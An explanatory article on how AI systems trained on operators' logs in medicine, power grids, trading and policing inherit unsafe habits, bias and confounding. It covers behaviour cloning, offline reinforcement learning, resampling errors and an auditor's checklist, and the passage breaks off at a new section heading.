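# AI Trained on Operator Logs: How Unsafe Habits Are Inherited and How to Audit for Them

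## What operator logs are and how AI systems learn from them

An operator log records the situations that operators, such as clinicians, grid dispatchers, traders and police officers, faced at work, what they did and, sometimes, what followed. Developers train AI systems on these logs to forecast events, advise staff or act on their own. A system trained this way can acquire the operators' skill, but also their unsafe habits, which are recurring patterns of action that cause harm or carry a risk that is unacceptable by an independent standard.

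An early example is a program that Dr Franglen, a member of staff at St George's Hospital Medical School in London, wrote in the 1970s to reduce the work of choosing which applicants to interview. *A Blot on the Profession*, a 1988 British Medical Journal editorial copied in the AI Incident Database, describes how he studied the selectors' choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection. In 1986 two senior lecturers reported to the Commission for Racial Equality that it marked down women and people with non-European-sounding names. The application form didn't ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. The Commission found the school guilty of discrimination. As many as 60 of some 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview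 purely because of their sex or origin.

According to the editorial, the program only reproduced the selectors' existing bias. Franglen tuned it by hand to match their decisions. A modern model learns this kind of match automatically, so no programmer has to write a line about surnames that a colleague might notice.

### What one row holds

A row in a log has up to three parts: a situation, an action and an outcome.

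| Log | Situation | Action | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treatment record | Age, vital signs, laboratory results, diagnoses, current drugs | A dose, a test order, an operation | Recovery, complication or death, if anyone recorded it |
| Grid snapshot and switching action | Power produced and consumed at each point, voltages, which lines connect where | Opening or closing a breaker, which reroutes the current | Line flows in later snapshots, with or without an overload |
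| Order and execution record | Prices and quantities on offer, the desk's current position | An order to buy or sell, with its size, price limit and venue | The quantity filled, the price paid, the later gain or loss |
| Crime report or stop record | Place, time, the alleged offence or the officer's grounds for suspicion | Filing a report, stopping, searching or arresting someone | An item found or not, a charge, a conviction |

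Operator logs vary considerably in detail. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) describes each four-hour step of an intensive-care stay with 44 measurements and two doses, one of intravenous fluid and one of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults* (Streiffer, Press and colleagues, 2026) represents a single visit to a doctor as 2,738 numbers and pairs them with the diagnoses and orders the clinician entered.

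The detail most often missing from operator logs is the operator's reason for acting. *Introducing machine learning for power system operation support* (Donnot, Guyon and colleagues, 2017) used a French grid archive that has a snapshot every five minutes but no note of why a breaker moved. Missing reasons can lead to confounding, a distortion that arises when something influences both the action and the outcome. Some cases and outcomes are never logged, which produces a different distortion called survivorship.

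### Three uses of the same rows

The most familiar use is to predict an outcome. The model estimates the average outcome $Y$ among past cases that resemble the present one, written $E[Y \mid S=s]$, where $s$ is the situation. Schwartz and Georgiadis (2025), in *Evidence Based Gait Analysis Interpretation Tools (EB-GAIT)*, built such models for children with walking disorders, most of whom had cerebral palsy. Their predictions of how far ankle movement would change were off by about 6 degrees on average, close to the error of measuring the same ankle twice. But the estimated outcome depends on the care that past patients received. A low predicted risk may mean that a patient is safe, or that similar patients did well because staff rushed to treat them. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, add that using a prediction is itself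 an intervention, because it changes what staff do and therefore the outcomes it was meant to forecast.

Other systems copy the action. This is imitation learning, and behaviour cloning is its simplest form. It produces a policy, a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each possible action, to every situation. The policy that the operators followed is the behaviour policy. If $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that a model with adjustable parameters $\theta$ gives to action $a$ in situation $s$, training on $N$ rows searches for the parameters that minimise

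$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i).$$

The loss falls as the model assigns more probability to what the operator did. For quantities such as doses, developers often instead minimise the squared difference between the model's dose and the recorded one. Neither formula includes what happened as a result of the operator's action.

Suppose 100 patients have identical readings, and clinicians gave a drug to 60 of them and wrongly withheld it from 40. The model minimizes the loss above by giving withholding a probability of 0.4, which preserves the mistake at its original rate. If the software then displays only the most probable action, it always recommends the drug, and the mistake disappears from its advice. But if clinicians had wrongly withheld the drug from 60 patients instead of 40, the software would recommend withholding it in every such case. If a model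 instead predicts doses by minimizing squared error, and half the patients received nothing and half received 10 units, its best-fitting answer is 5 units, which no clinician chose.

A good fit is therefore evidence that a model resembles the operators it copies, but of little else. Ren and Liao compared two sepsis models and found that the closer imitator recommended less treatment as they raised the patient's lactate, a blood marker of shock, although guidelines call for more. They attributed this to dying patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, but this is an inference because the records do not mark which patients those were. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, note that designers do not generally intend an imitator to outperform the person it copies. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement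 Learning* (2025) describes the result as a performance ceiling, because even perfect imitation of a flawed expert reproduces the flaws.

Offline reinforcement learning tries to do better than the operators. Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, set out its parts in clinical terms. At each stage $t$ the state $S_t$ summarises the patient's history, the action $A_t$ is the treatment, and the reward $R_t$ is a number reflecting how the treatment turned out. The value of a policy $\pi$ is the total reward to expect from following it over $T$ stages:

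$$V^{\pi} = E_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} R_t\right].$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning finds high-value policies by trial and error. Offline reinforcement learning has only a fixed log, so it must estimate the results of actions that the operators seldom or never took. Because those estimates are unreliable, many methods keep the new policy close to the behaviour policy, which also preserves the operators' old habits. Relaxing this constraint creates other problems. Matsson and colleagues describe a sepsis policy from 2017 that gave severely ill patients lower vasopressor doses than clinicians did, and no rationale could be read from the neural network behind it. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) reviews the technical remedies and concludes that none removes the need to ask why the operator chose the recorded action. Designers also choose the reward, and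 the policy receives no penalty for a harm they leave out of it.

Schwartz and Georgiadis simulated surgery to cut and rotate the thigh bone, comparing a rule that copied surgeons' past decisions with one that also used predicted outcomes. Operating whenever surgeons would probably have done so in the past led to more operations and no significant gain in walking. Operating only when past practice favoured it and the outcome model also predicted a clear benefit reduced the share of limbs operated on from 26% to 15%, and raised the average gain among treated limbs from 6 to 12 points on a standard gait score. These results are forecasts from the researchers' own models and have not yet been tested in patients.

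### What a system can inherit

Some inherited faults are actions that were wrong by the operators' own aims. Schwartz and Georgiadis report that surgeons at their own centre had recommended the thigh-bone operation for patients whose bone was twisted on examination but whose feet pointed normally when they walked. Earlier research found clearly sub-optimal results for such patients. A model fitted to the centre's decisions could well recommend the same operation, though the study did not test this. An action can also become an error over time. *Validation of a Novel Data-Driven Algorithm to Detect Atypical Prescriptions* used radiotherapy prescriptions from 1995 to 2021 to define what is typical, and a specialist who reviewed the prostate records judged them out of date. Such a tool could flag current practice as atypical.

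Even if every entry in a log is defensible by itself, the log as a whole can also pass on an unjustified skew in who or what receives attention. Streiffer and colleagues name dementia, osteoporosis and depression as conditions where past practice may perpetuate disparities, and argue that under-recognition of disease should be corrected, not imitated. They cite Obermeyer and colleagues' study of a widely used algorithm that learned from patients' past use of healthcare. The algorithm predicted well but systematically underestimated the needs of Black patients. *Machine learning prediction of physician-assigned treatment categories*, a study of heart patients, warns that a model of doctors' choices may learn referral tendencies and the local availability of resources as well as medicine. Police records can be skewed in a similar way, because officers record more offences where they spend more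 time.

A tolerated risk is the hardest fault to see. It is a danger that operators came to accept because it seldom or never led to visible harm. An error tends to show up as worse outcomes, and a skew in the data shows up when someone counts the people left out, but a tolerated risk is usually followed by good outcomes. A model trained to predict outcomes will therefore rate the practice as safe, and a policy trained to copy operators will repeat it. Offline reinforcement learning may even favor the practice, because a shortcut that saves time and has never yet ended badly gets a high reward.

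### How a risk becomes routine

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the standard account of how people come to accept such risks, the normalization of deviance, in a study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in January 1986. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a gradual drift in which people come to treat a practice that violates safety norms as normal because it repeatedly doesn't lead to disaster. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan recalls that she expected to find managers who knowingly broke the rules, but the archives showed that the organisation had a clear decision procedure and followed it.

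The flaw lay in the O-rings, rubber seals that kept hot gas inside the booster rockets. Engineers knew that the seals eroded, but they could examine them only after each flight. Vaughan, in *System Effects*, describes how they came to discount the warnings. Damage on one mission was followed by less damage or none on the next, so engineers believed that they had fixed the problem. Other incidents arose in such unusual circumstances that a repeat seemed unlikely. Eventually erosion occurred so often that it seemed to show the machine was behaving as predicted. Each safe return strengthened the belief that the flaw did not threaten flight. The formal review before each launch did not correct this belief, because the reviewers depended on analysis from the same project groups that had already accepted the risk.

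An operator log of the space shuttle's flights before the *Challenger* accident would show 24 decisions to launch and 24 safe returns, some with eroded seals. A model trained to imitate those decisions would recommend launching again, and so would a model rewarded for safe returns.

How widely the idea applies is less certain. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found consistent evidence of the same dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. Banja (2010), in *The normalization of deviance in healthcare delivery*, argues that even flagrant departures from medical standards can persist for years. Trading and policing are not among the fields reviewed, so applying the idea to them rests on analogy. The famous cases are also all disasters, and Barkett and colleagues concede that their own examples show how the drift works but not how often it ends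 in failure. Some departures even improve on a bad rule. The definition of an unsafe habit therefore relies on an independent standard rather than the rulebook or the record of outcomes.

### Laundering

Laundering means making a past human practice look objective by passing it through a model. St George's hoped that its program would remove inconsistencies between selectors. The program turned judgements that a colleague might have challenged in a meeting into scores. Many of the staff did not know what it contained, and those who did failed to report the bias.

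People can mistake a prediction of what operators would do for advice about what to do, even when no one intends to deceive them. Developers treat the operators' decisions as the correct answers, measure accuracy by agreement with them, and then show the output to people who never saw the original decisions. The model's name can add to the confusion. Schwartz and Georgiadis use "propensity model" and "treatment recommendation model" interchangeably for a calculation that estimates how likely their centre's surgeons would have been to operate. They are open about this, call the result a second opinion, and state that consistent practice need not be good practice. Still, a surgeon who reads "recommendation" beside a green cell could easily take it for a finding about what works.

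Expert review can miss an unsafe habit, since reviewers who share the habit will see nothing wrong with it. Streiffer and colleagues had ten clinicians judge 799 visits without knowing whether the diagnoses and orders came from a model or from the real clinician. The reviewers objected to the model's diagnoses about as often as to the real clinician's, but more often to its orders. This is fair evidence that the diagnoses were plausible, and only weak evidence that the model had no unsafe habits.

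### The case for using logs

For many tasks, the alternatives to copying operators are worse. In medicine, learning by trial and error would mean giving patients treatments to see what happens. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, notes that demonstrations can also be easier and safer than letting a robot explore freely. Correct answers to train on are often unavailable too. Streiffer and colleagues trained their model to copy clinicians, using 508,524 primary-care visits, partly because many such visits end without a definitive diagnosis and paying experts to diagnose each case would cost too much. They also cite research in which the pooled judgement of a group of clinicians was often better than that of its individual members.

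Logs also hold tacit knowledge, which operators have but nobody has written down. Donnot and colleagues cite a breaker in poor condition that dispatchers rarely touch. They also expect staff to accept advice more readily when it resembles what staff have done before.

Some evidence suggests that past practice deserves this respect. In the gait records, walking scores improved by about 10 points where surgery closely matched the centre's habits and hardly at all where it went against them. Surgeons may have departed from habit mostly in difficult cases, which could explain some of the difference. Matsson and colleagues built policies from the treatments that clinicians chose most often, and estimated that on average these would do better than current care in both rheumatoid arthritis and sepsis. Refusing to learn from logs at all would discard this knowledge along with the faults.

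The work starts with establishing what the log records and which of the recorded habits are unsafe, then dealing with the reasons and outcomes missing from it. The next steps are choosing what to train on and trying to estimate, from records alone, how the resulting policy would perform. Audits for treatment, grid dispatch, trading and policing follow, and then the monitoring that a system needs once people act on its advice.

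## Establishing what the log records and which habits in it are unsafe

People and devices enter the values in an operator log at particular times and for particular purposes, so a pattern in the values can come from how staff kept the record as well as from how they did the work. An auditor has to separate the two before calling any habit unsafe.

### Questions to ask of every field

For each field that a model will use, the auditor finds out who wrote it, when and why, and what the operator knew at the time but did not record in it. Database documentation often gives little more than a column's name and type, so the auditor usually has to ask the staff who fill in the field.

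The person who wrote an entry may not be the person who made the decision. A nurse may type an order that a doctor gave by telephone, and software may split one trader's order into hundreds of smaller ones. If the log lists the wrong person, a later comparison between operators will compare the people who typed the entries instead of the people who made the decisions.

Timing is just as easy to misread. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, give the example of a diabetes code, which is dated to the day a doctor made the diagnosis, not the day the disease began. Dates that developers calculate afterwards need the same scrutiny. Many models for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, learn to predict an onset time calculated from the record using a formal definition called Sepsis-3. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge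 from clinician-recommended treatment* (2025) reports a study in which researchers described cases to 153 clinicians at three medical centres and asked when they would start treatment. On average, the clinicians would have started seven hours before the labelled onset. A model that alerted staff six hours before that onset would appear to give early warning, but its alert would come an hour after clinicians would, on average, have started treatment.

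What an entry can show depends on why it was recorded. Verheij, Curcin and colleagues (2018) point out in *Possible Sources of Bias in Primary Care Electronic Health Record Data* that staff record routine data mainly to manage the care of individual patients, so the data may not suit other purposes. Payment also affects what staff record. Agniel and colleagues cite research in which financial incentives to screen for depression greatly increased the number of new diagnoses, which anyone reading the data alone could mistake for a rise in the illness. Tech Brew (2021) describes a sepsis model from Epic Systems, a large American supplier of health-record software, that was trained to predict when doctors would submit bills for sepsis treatment, which isn't always when symptoms first appear.

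What the operator knew is the hardest of these to recover. A doctor may have seen that a patient was grey and sweating, or a dispatcher may have taken a call about an approaching storm, without the log recording it. Interviews help, and simulation can recover some dispatchers' motives. Hospitals also have audit logs, which automatically record who opened which part of a patient's chart and when. *Clinical Audit Logs as Multi-Axial Traces of Care Delivery* (2026) follows one such event, a physician opening a stroke patient's scan result at 07:42. The event is part of the physician's working session, which also includes two other patients, as well as the stroke patient's own evaluation, a period when other staff were using charts, and a time-sensitive stroke protocol. Audit logs can show that a doctor chose a treatment before opening a relevant result, but not whether a doctor who opened the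 result took it in, or what a colleague said in the corridor.

The auditor should also read a sample of cases by hand. Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues (2011), in *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records*, compared a simple automatic extraction of pneumonia cases with a carefully curated set. The two were close overall, but errors in a minority of cases substantially changed the measured mortality. Stricter selection improved the match, though the researchers warn that a much narrower group may have its own hard-to-estimate biases. Because a few wrong rows can distort results this much, the sample should overrepresent rare outcomes such as deaths, overloads and large losses.

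### Records as traces of staff behaviour

Much of a correct measurement's predictive power can come from someone's decision to order it. Agniel and colleagues tried to predict three-year survival from the laboratory tests of 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals in a year between 2005 and 2006. They separated each result from the circumstances of the order, such as the hour, the day of the week and the time since the previous test. For 233 of 272 types of test, whether a test was ordered was significantly associated with survival, whatever the result. For 211 of these, patients who had the test were more likely to die, while the other 22, which included cholesterol tests typical of routine check-ups, were associated with a lower risk of death.

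For example, patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am had a three-year survival rate of 85.4%. Patients tested at 4 pm did better even when their count was abnormally low (93.0%) or high (91.4%). Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, so the hour of the test reflects how worried the doctor was.

For 174 types of test, some information about the test improved on a prediction of survival from age, sex and race. For 118 of those, the timing of the test predicted survival better than its result. Each model used only one type of test, so timing might matter less in a model that combines hundreds of measurements.

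Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) showed in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* how this can make a commercial product look more accurate than it is. They tested the Epic sepsis model on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. The model calculated a risk score every 20 minutes, and its inputs included whether the patient was receiving antibiotics. They measured its accuracy by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. They then restricted the test to earlier and earlier scores.

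| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before that point and before clinicians ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

About 5% of the stays involved sepsis, so an alert at the earliest stage carried almost no information. In 84.8% of sepsis cases, clinicians had placed at least one of the listed orders before the patient met the criteria.

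Some of the fall occurs because there is less data early in a stay, which makes prediction harder. To gauge this effect, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, leaving out clinicians' orders. When they excluded scores from after the first order, its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, less than the Epic model's fall from 0.62 to 0.47. The difference suggests that the Epic model relied partly on what clinicians had already noticed. The study covers one hospital and an older product. Duke AI Health's *Friday Roundup* (2026) lists a validation study of an updated Epic tool.

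A model can score well using only data on what clinicians did. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, trained models on 42.9 million admissions using only administrative data, such as first-day charges. The models predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.89, close to that of published models that used the full medical record.

An auditor can check whether a model relies on staff behaviour by training a second model only on whether and when staff took each measurement, without the values. If the second model does nearly as well, much of the original's accuracy may come from staff behaviour. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* includes a check on how much the pattern of measurement contributes, because doctors test sicker patients more often and order many tests when they suspect a problem.

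Data cleaning can strengthen the effect. Developers often discard patients with too few measurements. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) found that, among 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care, severely ill patients had laboratory results on about five times as many days as the healthiest. Requiring a minimum number of measurements would therefore remove mostly healthy people.

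Some systems use staff behaviour openly. CONCERN, an early-warning system for hospital patients, treats the frequency and timing of nurses' assessments as a sign that they are worried, as Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains. AMIA, an American association for medical informatics, reports that a trial in two health systems found a 35.6% reduction in the risk of death and hospital stays more than half a day shorter. Nurses can find it hard to justify a worry that vital signs don't yet support, according to *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, so passing the worry on is useful. But doctors need to know that the score reflects nurses' concern. If the display presented it as an independent measure of the patient's condition, they could mistake a colleague's suspicion for a second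 piece of evidence.

Once data has been recorded, it is sometimes impossible to separate the patient's condition from the care process. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) describes a mathematical limit on this separation, which applies whether analysts split one dataset into results and ordering patterns or compare several hospitals. Tests that staff perform on every patient can help, because who receives them doesn't depend on anyone's suspicion. For a condition that is either present or absent, two such tests are enough if their errors are independent and the hospitals differ in their mix of patients. Marking which fields staff record for every patient is therefore useful.

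### When resampling reverses cause and effect

Staff take measurements and change treatments at irregular times, but most reinforcement learning methods expect one state and one action per step. Developers therefore often resample the log by cutting the timeline into windows of equal width $\Delta t$, also called bins, and combining whatever falls inside each. They must then decide which window's measurements to pair with which window's treatment, and both obvious choices can cause errors.

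Suppose one window runs from 4:00 to 8:00 and the next from 8:00 to 12:00. A patient's blood glucose is normal until it jumps at 9:10. A nurse raises the insulin at 9:24, and by 11:00 the glucose has fallen. If developers pair measurements and treatment from the same window, the state that supposedly prompted the insulin includes the 11:00 reading, which the insulin helped produce. This is look-ahead bias, because the model learns from information that nobody had at 9:24.

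The usual remedy is to take the state from one window and the action from the next, as Sun and Tang (2025) do in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*. In the example, though, this makes the nurse appear to raise the insulin in response to the normal readings before 8:00 and makes the glucose jump at 9:10 appear to follow the dose. An auditor could then mistake a sensible reaction for an unsafe habit of raising insulin when glucose is normal.

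*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) looked for this reversal in the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions. It found about 41,000 cases in which staff responded to high or low glucose with the appropriate change in insulin. In more than 70% of them, the reading and the response fell into the same window, which reversed their order. Wider windows made this more common.

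Simple arithmetic shows why the figure is so high. If staff respond after $\ell$ minutes, and the reading is equally likely to come at any point in a window of $\Delta t$ minutes, the chance that both events share a window is

$$P(\text{same window}) = 1 - \frac{\ell}{\Delta t}, \qquad \ell < \Delta t.$$

The median time to respond to high glucose was 14 minutes. With that delay, the high reading and the response have a 77% chance of falling in the same one-hour window and a 94% chance of falling in the same four-hour window. Averaging within windows also hid many episodes of high and low glucose and merged separate dose changes into one.

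Resampling is very common. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies of offline reinforcement learning from 2016 to 2026 and found that 43 used resampled data. Of 13 earlier sepsis studies that Sun and Tang list, 11 used four-hour windows, a convention popularized by the AI Clinician, a 2018 system for recommending sepsis treatment. These counts don't show how many studies paired a state with treatment from the same window, so an auditor has to read each project's code to find out.

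Frost and colleagues also tested the effect on finished policies. They used a type 1 diabetes simulator approved by the US Food and Drug Administration and split its 30 virtual patients into 18 for training, six for tuning and six for the final test. A competent but imperfect program played the clinician, changing the insulin rate at random intervals of 10 minutes to two hours. The researchers kept one copy of its log with the original timing, filled in another to show a decision every 10 minutes, and averaged two more over two-hour and four-hour windows. They then trained three algorithms on each copy, one that imitates the clinician and two that use offline reinforcement learning, and had the resulting policies treat the test patients.

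Both reinforcement learning algorithms did best with the original timing and clearly outperformed the simulated clinician. Every policy trained on four-hour windows did worse than the clinician, and up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original timing. The researchers also estimated each policy's performance from the logs alone, the only kind of evidence in 45 of the 50 studies they had reviewed. On the binned logs, these estimates were 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies' actual performance in the simulator.

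The size of the effect may differ in a real hospital. The simulated clinician acted at random times, whereas real staff tend to act sooner when a patient deteriorates, and the virtual patients had far fewer measurements than real ones. Sun and Tang's comparison of policies on 18,377 real intensive-care stays gives weaker support for shorter steps. Policies with one-hour and two-hour steps were the most stable and did best overall, but the pattern depended on the learning method. On four-hour test data, policies with one-, two- and four-hour steps scored almost the same. Sun and Tang also had to estimate performance from binned records, and Frost and colleagues found such estimates too optimistic.

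Developers can avoid much of the problem by keeping the original timestamps and using a method that accounts for the time between decisions. If they have already resampled the data, the auditor should trace a sample of rows back to the raw events and check that each action follows the measurements that prompted it. Other logs need this check too. If a grid archive stores a snapshot every five minutes, an overload and the switching that relieved it can both occur between two snapshots, so the archive doesn't show which came first.

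### Judging the practice itself

Once the rows are reliable, the auditor can check whether the practice they record is safe. Risks that people tolerate usually cause no harm, so the log may show good outcomes even for an unsafe practice. The auditor therefore compares the practice with a standard that comes from neither the log nor the people who produced it. This standard may be a clinical guideline for a treatment, the current a power line can carry without overheating, or the grounds the law requires for a police stop. Incident reports can reveal dangers that no rule covers.

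Where possible, the auditor turns the standard into a rule that a computer can apply to every row, counts the breaches and asks an outside expert to read a sample. Language models can help when the relevant facts are in written notes. Researchers at UC San Diego Health (2026) used them to assess emergency department care for patients with severe sepsis. But staff usually write such notes about their own work, so anything they leave out will also be missing from the assessment.

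A breach is a reason to investigate, and it may have a good explanation that nobody recorded, as with the sepsis patients in Ren and Liao's study.

Each type of standard has gaps. Guidelines tend to handle common situations better than unusual ones, and the experts who write them may share their profession's habits. Keeping a power line within its physical limit doesn't guarantee that the grid could survive the loss of another line. A lawful stop can still be part of an unfair pattern. Incident reports depend on someone noticing a problem and choosing to report it, and Agniel and colleagues cite research showing that medical organisations reported patients' falls inconsistently. A ward with few reports may be safe, or its staff may report less. Near misses, such as the shuttle's eroded seals, deserve particular attention because they may be the only warning of a tolerated risk before an accident.

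Comparing operators who faced similar cases can reveal habits that no written standard mentions. The auditor fits a model to the decisions of everyone except operator $j$, and uses it to calculate how often colleagues would have taken action $a$ in $j$'s cases:

$$E_j = \sum_{i \in \text{cases of } j} \hat{p}_{-j}(a \mid s_i).$$

Here $\hat{p}_{-j}(a \mid s_i)$ is the estimated probability that a colleague would take action $a$ in situation $s_i$. Suppose a doctor prescribed a drug to 70 of 200 patients, but the model predicts 40 prescriptions. If the model's estimates for colleagues are accurate, chance alone would seldom shift the count by more than about 11, so the difference of 30 needs an explanation.

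The comparison is fairest when a rota decides who handles which case. Otherwise a specialist who takes the hardest cases will look like an outlier. Even cases that look identical in the log may differ because of a hidden confounder, meaning one that nobody recorded.

A difference between operators isn't enough to tell who is right, since the outlier may be the only person following the current guideline. And a habit that everyone shares, like the decision to launch the shuttle, produces no variation. Comparison with other sites sometimes exposes a shared habit. Agniel and colleagues cite studies in which opioid prescribing rose at different rates in different medical practices, and in which doctors in Western countries generally used a common prostate test more than doctors in Asia. If a whole profession has the same habit, only an outside standard can expose it.

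The auditor must also check whether the standard changed during the years the log covers. *Diagnosis, testing, treatment, and outcomes*, a study of American patients with advanced lung cancer, notes that treatment guidelines changed while it was under way. Some mutations that doctors could act on in 2021 had not appeared in the guidelines between 2012 and 2018. A doctor who didn't test for one of those mutations in 2014 was following the guidelines of the day. A model that learned from that doctor's records to skip the test now would be giving outdated advice. The auditor must therefore judge each habit by the standard of its time, to be fair to the operator, and by today's standard, to decide whether a model should learn it.

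*Variation in methods, results and reporting in electronic health record-based studies*, a review of research on gout care, advises researchers to consider changes in guidelines, payment and policy. A practical method is to list the dates of such changes and plot how often each action and code appears before and after them. If a diagnosis becomes twice as common the month a new payment begins, the payment is a more likely cause than a rise in the disease.

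This check works poorly for gradual change such as the normalization of deviance, so the auditor should also look for slow trends over the whole log. The written standard may also have been loosened to fit what operators were already doing. The auditor can detect this by reading older versions of the standard and the reasons given for each revision.

If some operators break an outside standard and others follow it, the log contains examples of better practice that developers can use. If every operator breaks it, the log has no such examples, and a model that copies even the best-rated operator will repeat the fault. If all operators share a practice that breaks no known standard, it may be sound, or it may be a tolerated risk that nobody has written a rule about, so the auditor should record it as unresolved.

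### A form for the auditor

The auditor fills in the first table once for each field and the second once for each habit. The examples are the white blood cell count and the thigh-bone operation that Schwartz and Georgiadis described.

| Field | What to enter | Example: white blood cell count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who wrote it? | The person, device or program, and whoever made the decision behind it | Laboratory equipment, after a clinician ordered the test |
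| When? | The event that the timestamp marks, and any other times available | Time of the order; ask for the sample and result times |
| For what purpose? | Care, payment, legal record or research | Care of the individual patient |
| What did the operator know that is missing? | Findings from interviews, notes and audit logs | Why the clinician suspected illness |
| Does it trace staff behaviour? | Accuracy with the values removed; whether staff record it for everyone | Yes: the hour of the order helps to predict survival |
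| Has anyone resampled it? | Window width, how states and actions pair up, and the result of checking raw events | Check the code, then trace 50 rows by hand |

| Habit | What to enter | Example: operating on a twisted thigh bone when the feet point normally |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which outside standard applies? | Its source, version and date; the share of cases that break it; what it doesn't cover | Earlier research found clearly sub-optimal results; count the matching operations |
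| Do operators differ? | Actual and expected counts for each operator; comparison with other sites | Compare surgeons at the centre, then other centres |
| Did the standard change? | Dates of changes; whether the practice was sound then and is sound now | Compare the date of the research with the dates of the operations |
| Could a missing reason explain it? | What an outside expert found in a sample of cases | Ask a surgeon from another centre to read the notes |
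| Finding | Unsafe, sound or unresolved, with the name of the person who decided | Suspected unsafe, awaiting the outside surgeon's review |

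## Confounding: when the reason for an action is missing from the record

A model trained on an accurate log of good practice can still be dangerous. Operators usually act for a reason, and that reason often also affects the outcome. In medicine the reason for a treatment is called its indication, so epidemiologists call the resulting distortion confounding by indication. It can make intensive care look deadly because the sickest patients receive it, or make a dangerous illness look harmless because doctors treat it so well.

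### The pneumonia patients with asthma

The best-known case comes from a large project in the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and low-risk patients treated as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one method, which produced readable rules, learned the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

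The pneumonia patients with asthma in the data really did die less often than pneumonia patients in general, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care and that care worked well. The model's inputs described the patients but not the care they later received, so the benefit of the care appeared to be a benefit of having asthma.

Suppose intensive care cuts the death rate of asthma patients from 20% to 5%, and all of them receive it.

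| Patients | Care in the log | Deaths in the log | Deaths if all receive ordinary care |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 with asthma | Intensive | 50 (5%) | 200 (20%) |
| 1,000 without asthma | Ordinary | 100 (10%) | 100 (10%) |
| Total | | 150 | 300 |

A triage model trained on this log would predict a 5% risk for patients with asthma and 10% for the rest. A test on further records from the same hospital would confirm both figures. If the hospital then stopped sending asthma patients to intensive care, total deaths would double. Even if the empty beds went to the other patients and intensive care saved every one of them, 200 people would die, 50 more than before. And if the hospital sent the asthma patients home, it might never record what happened to them, a problem called selective labels.

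More data of the same kind wouldn't reveal the 20% figure, because the log contains no asthma patient who received ordinary care (a lack of overlap).

The obvious fixes are crude. If developers delete the asthma field, the model in the example predicts a 7.5% risk for everyone, which is still far too low for asthma patients who don't get intensive care. Caruana and colleagues also mention recording every asthma patient as a death. That would keep these patients in hospital, but the records would no longer distinguish needing care from dying.

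The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which had an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted inputs. The team still decided not to use the networks with patients, because it could have corrected the asthma error but had no good way to find others like it. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. Logistic regression had learned the asthma error too, but the team could see the weight for asthma and change it.

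Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a model that graphs each input's contribution, using data from 14,199 patients in the original project. On this data, it was at least as accurate as the other methods they compared, and it reproduced the asthma pattern. It also linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to lower risk, which the original researchers had not noticed. Caruana's team suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it. A readable model therefore makes such errors easier to find, provided that the reviewer knows enough medicine to question the patterns it shows.

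Whether the pattern is an error depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022) notes that the unrepaired model is correct for insurers, who need to know how patients will fare under existing care. It becomes wrong when a hospital uses it to decide what care to give.

A model that copied the doctors in the invented example would do better, because it would send every asthma patient to intensive care. But suppose the doctors learned about the asthma by talking to patients, and nobody wrote it down. The 2,000 patients would then look alike in the log, with half of them sent to intensive care. A model that copied this pattern perfectly would send a random half to intensive care, leaving 500 asthma patients in ordinary care. If intensive care makes no difference to the other patients, 225 people would die instead of 150.

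### Two kinds of hidden cause

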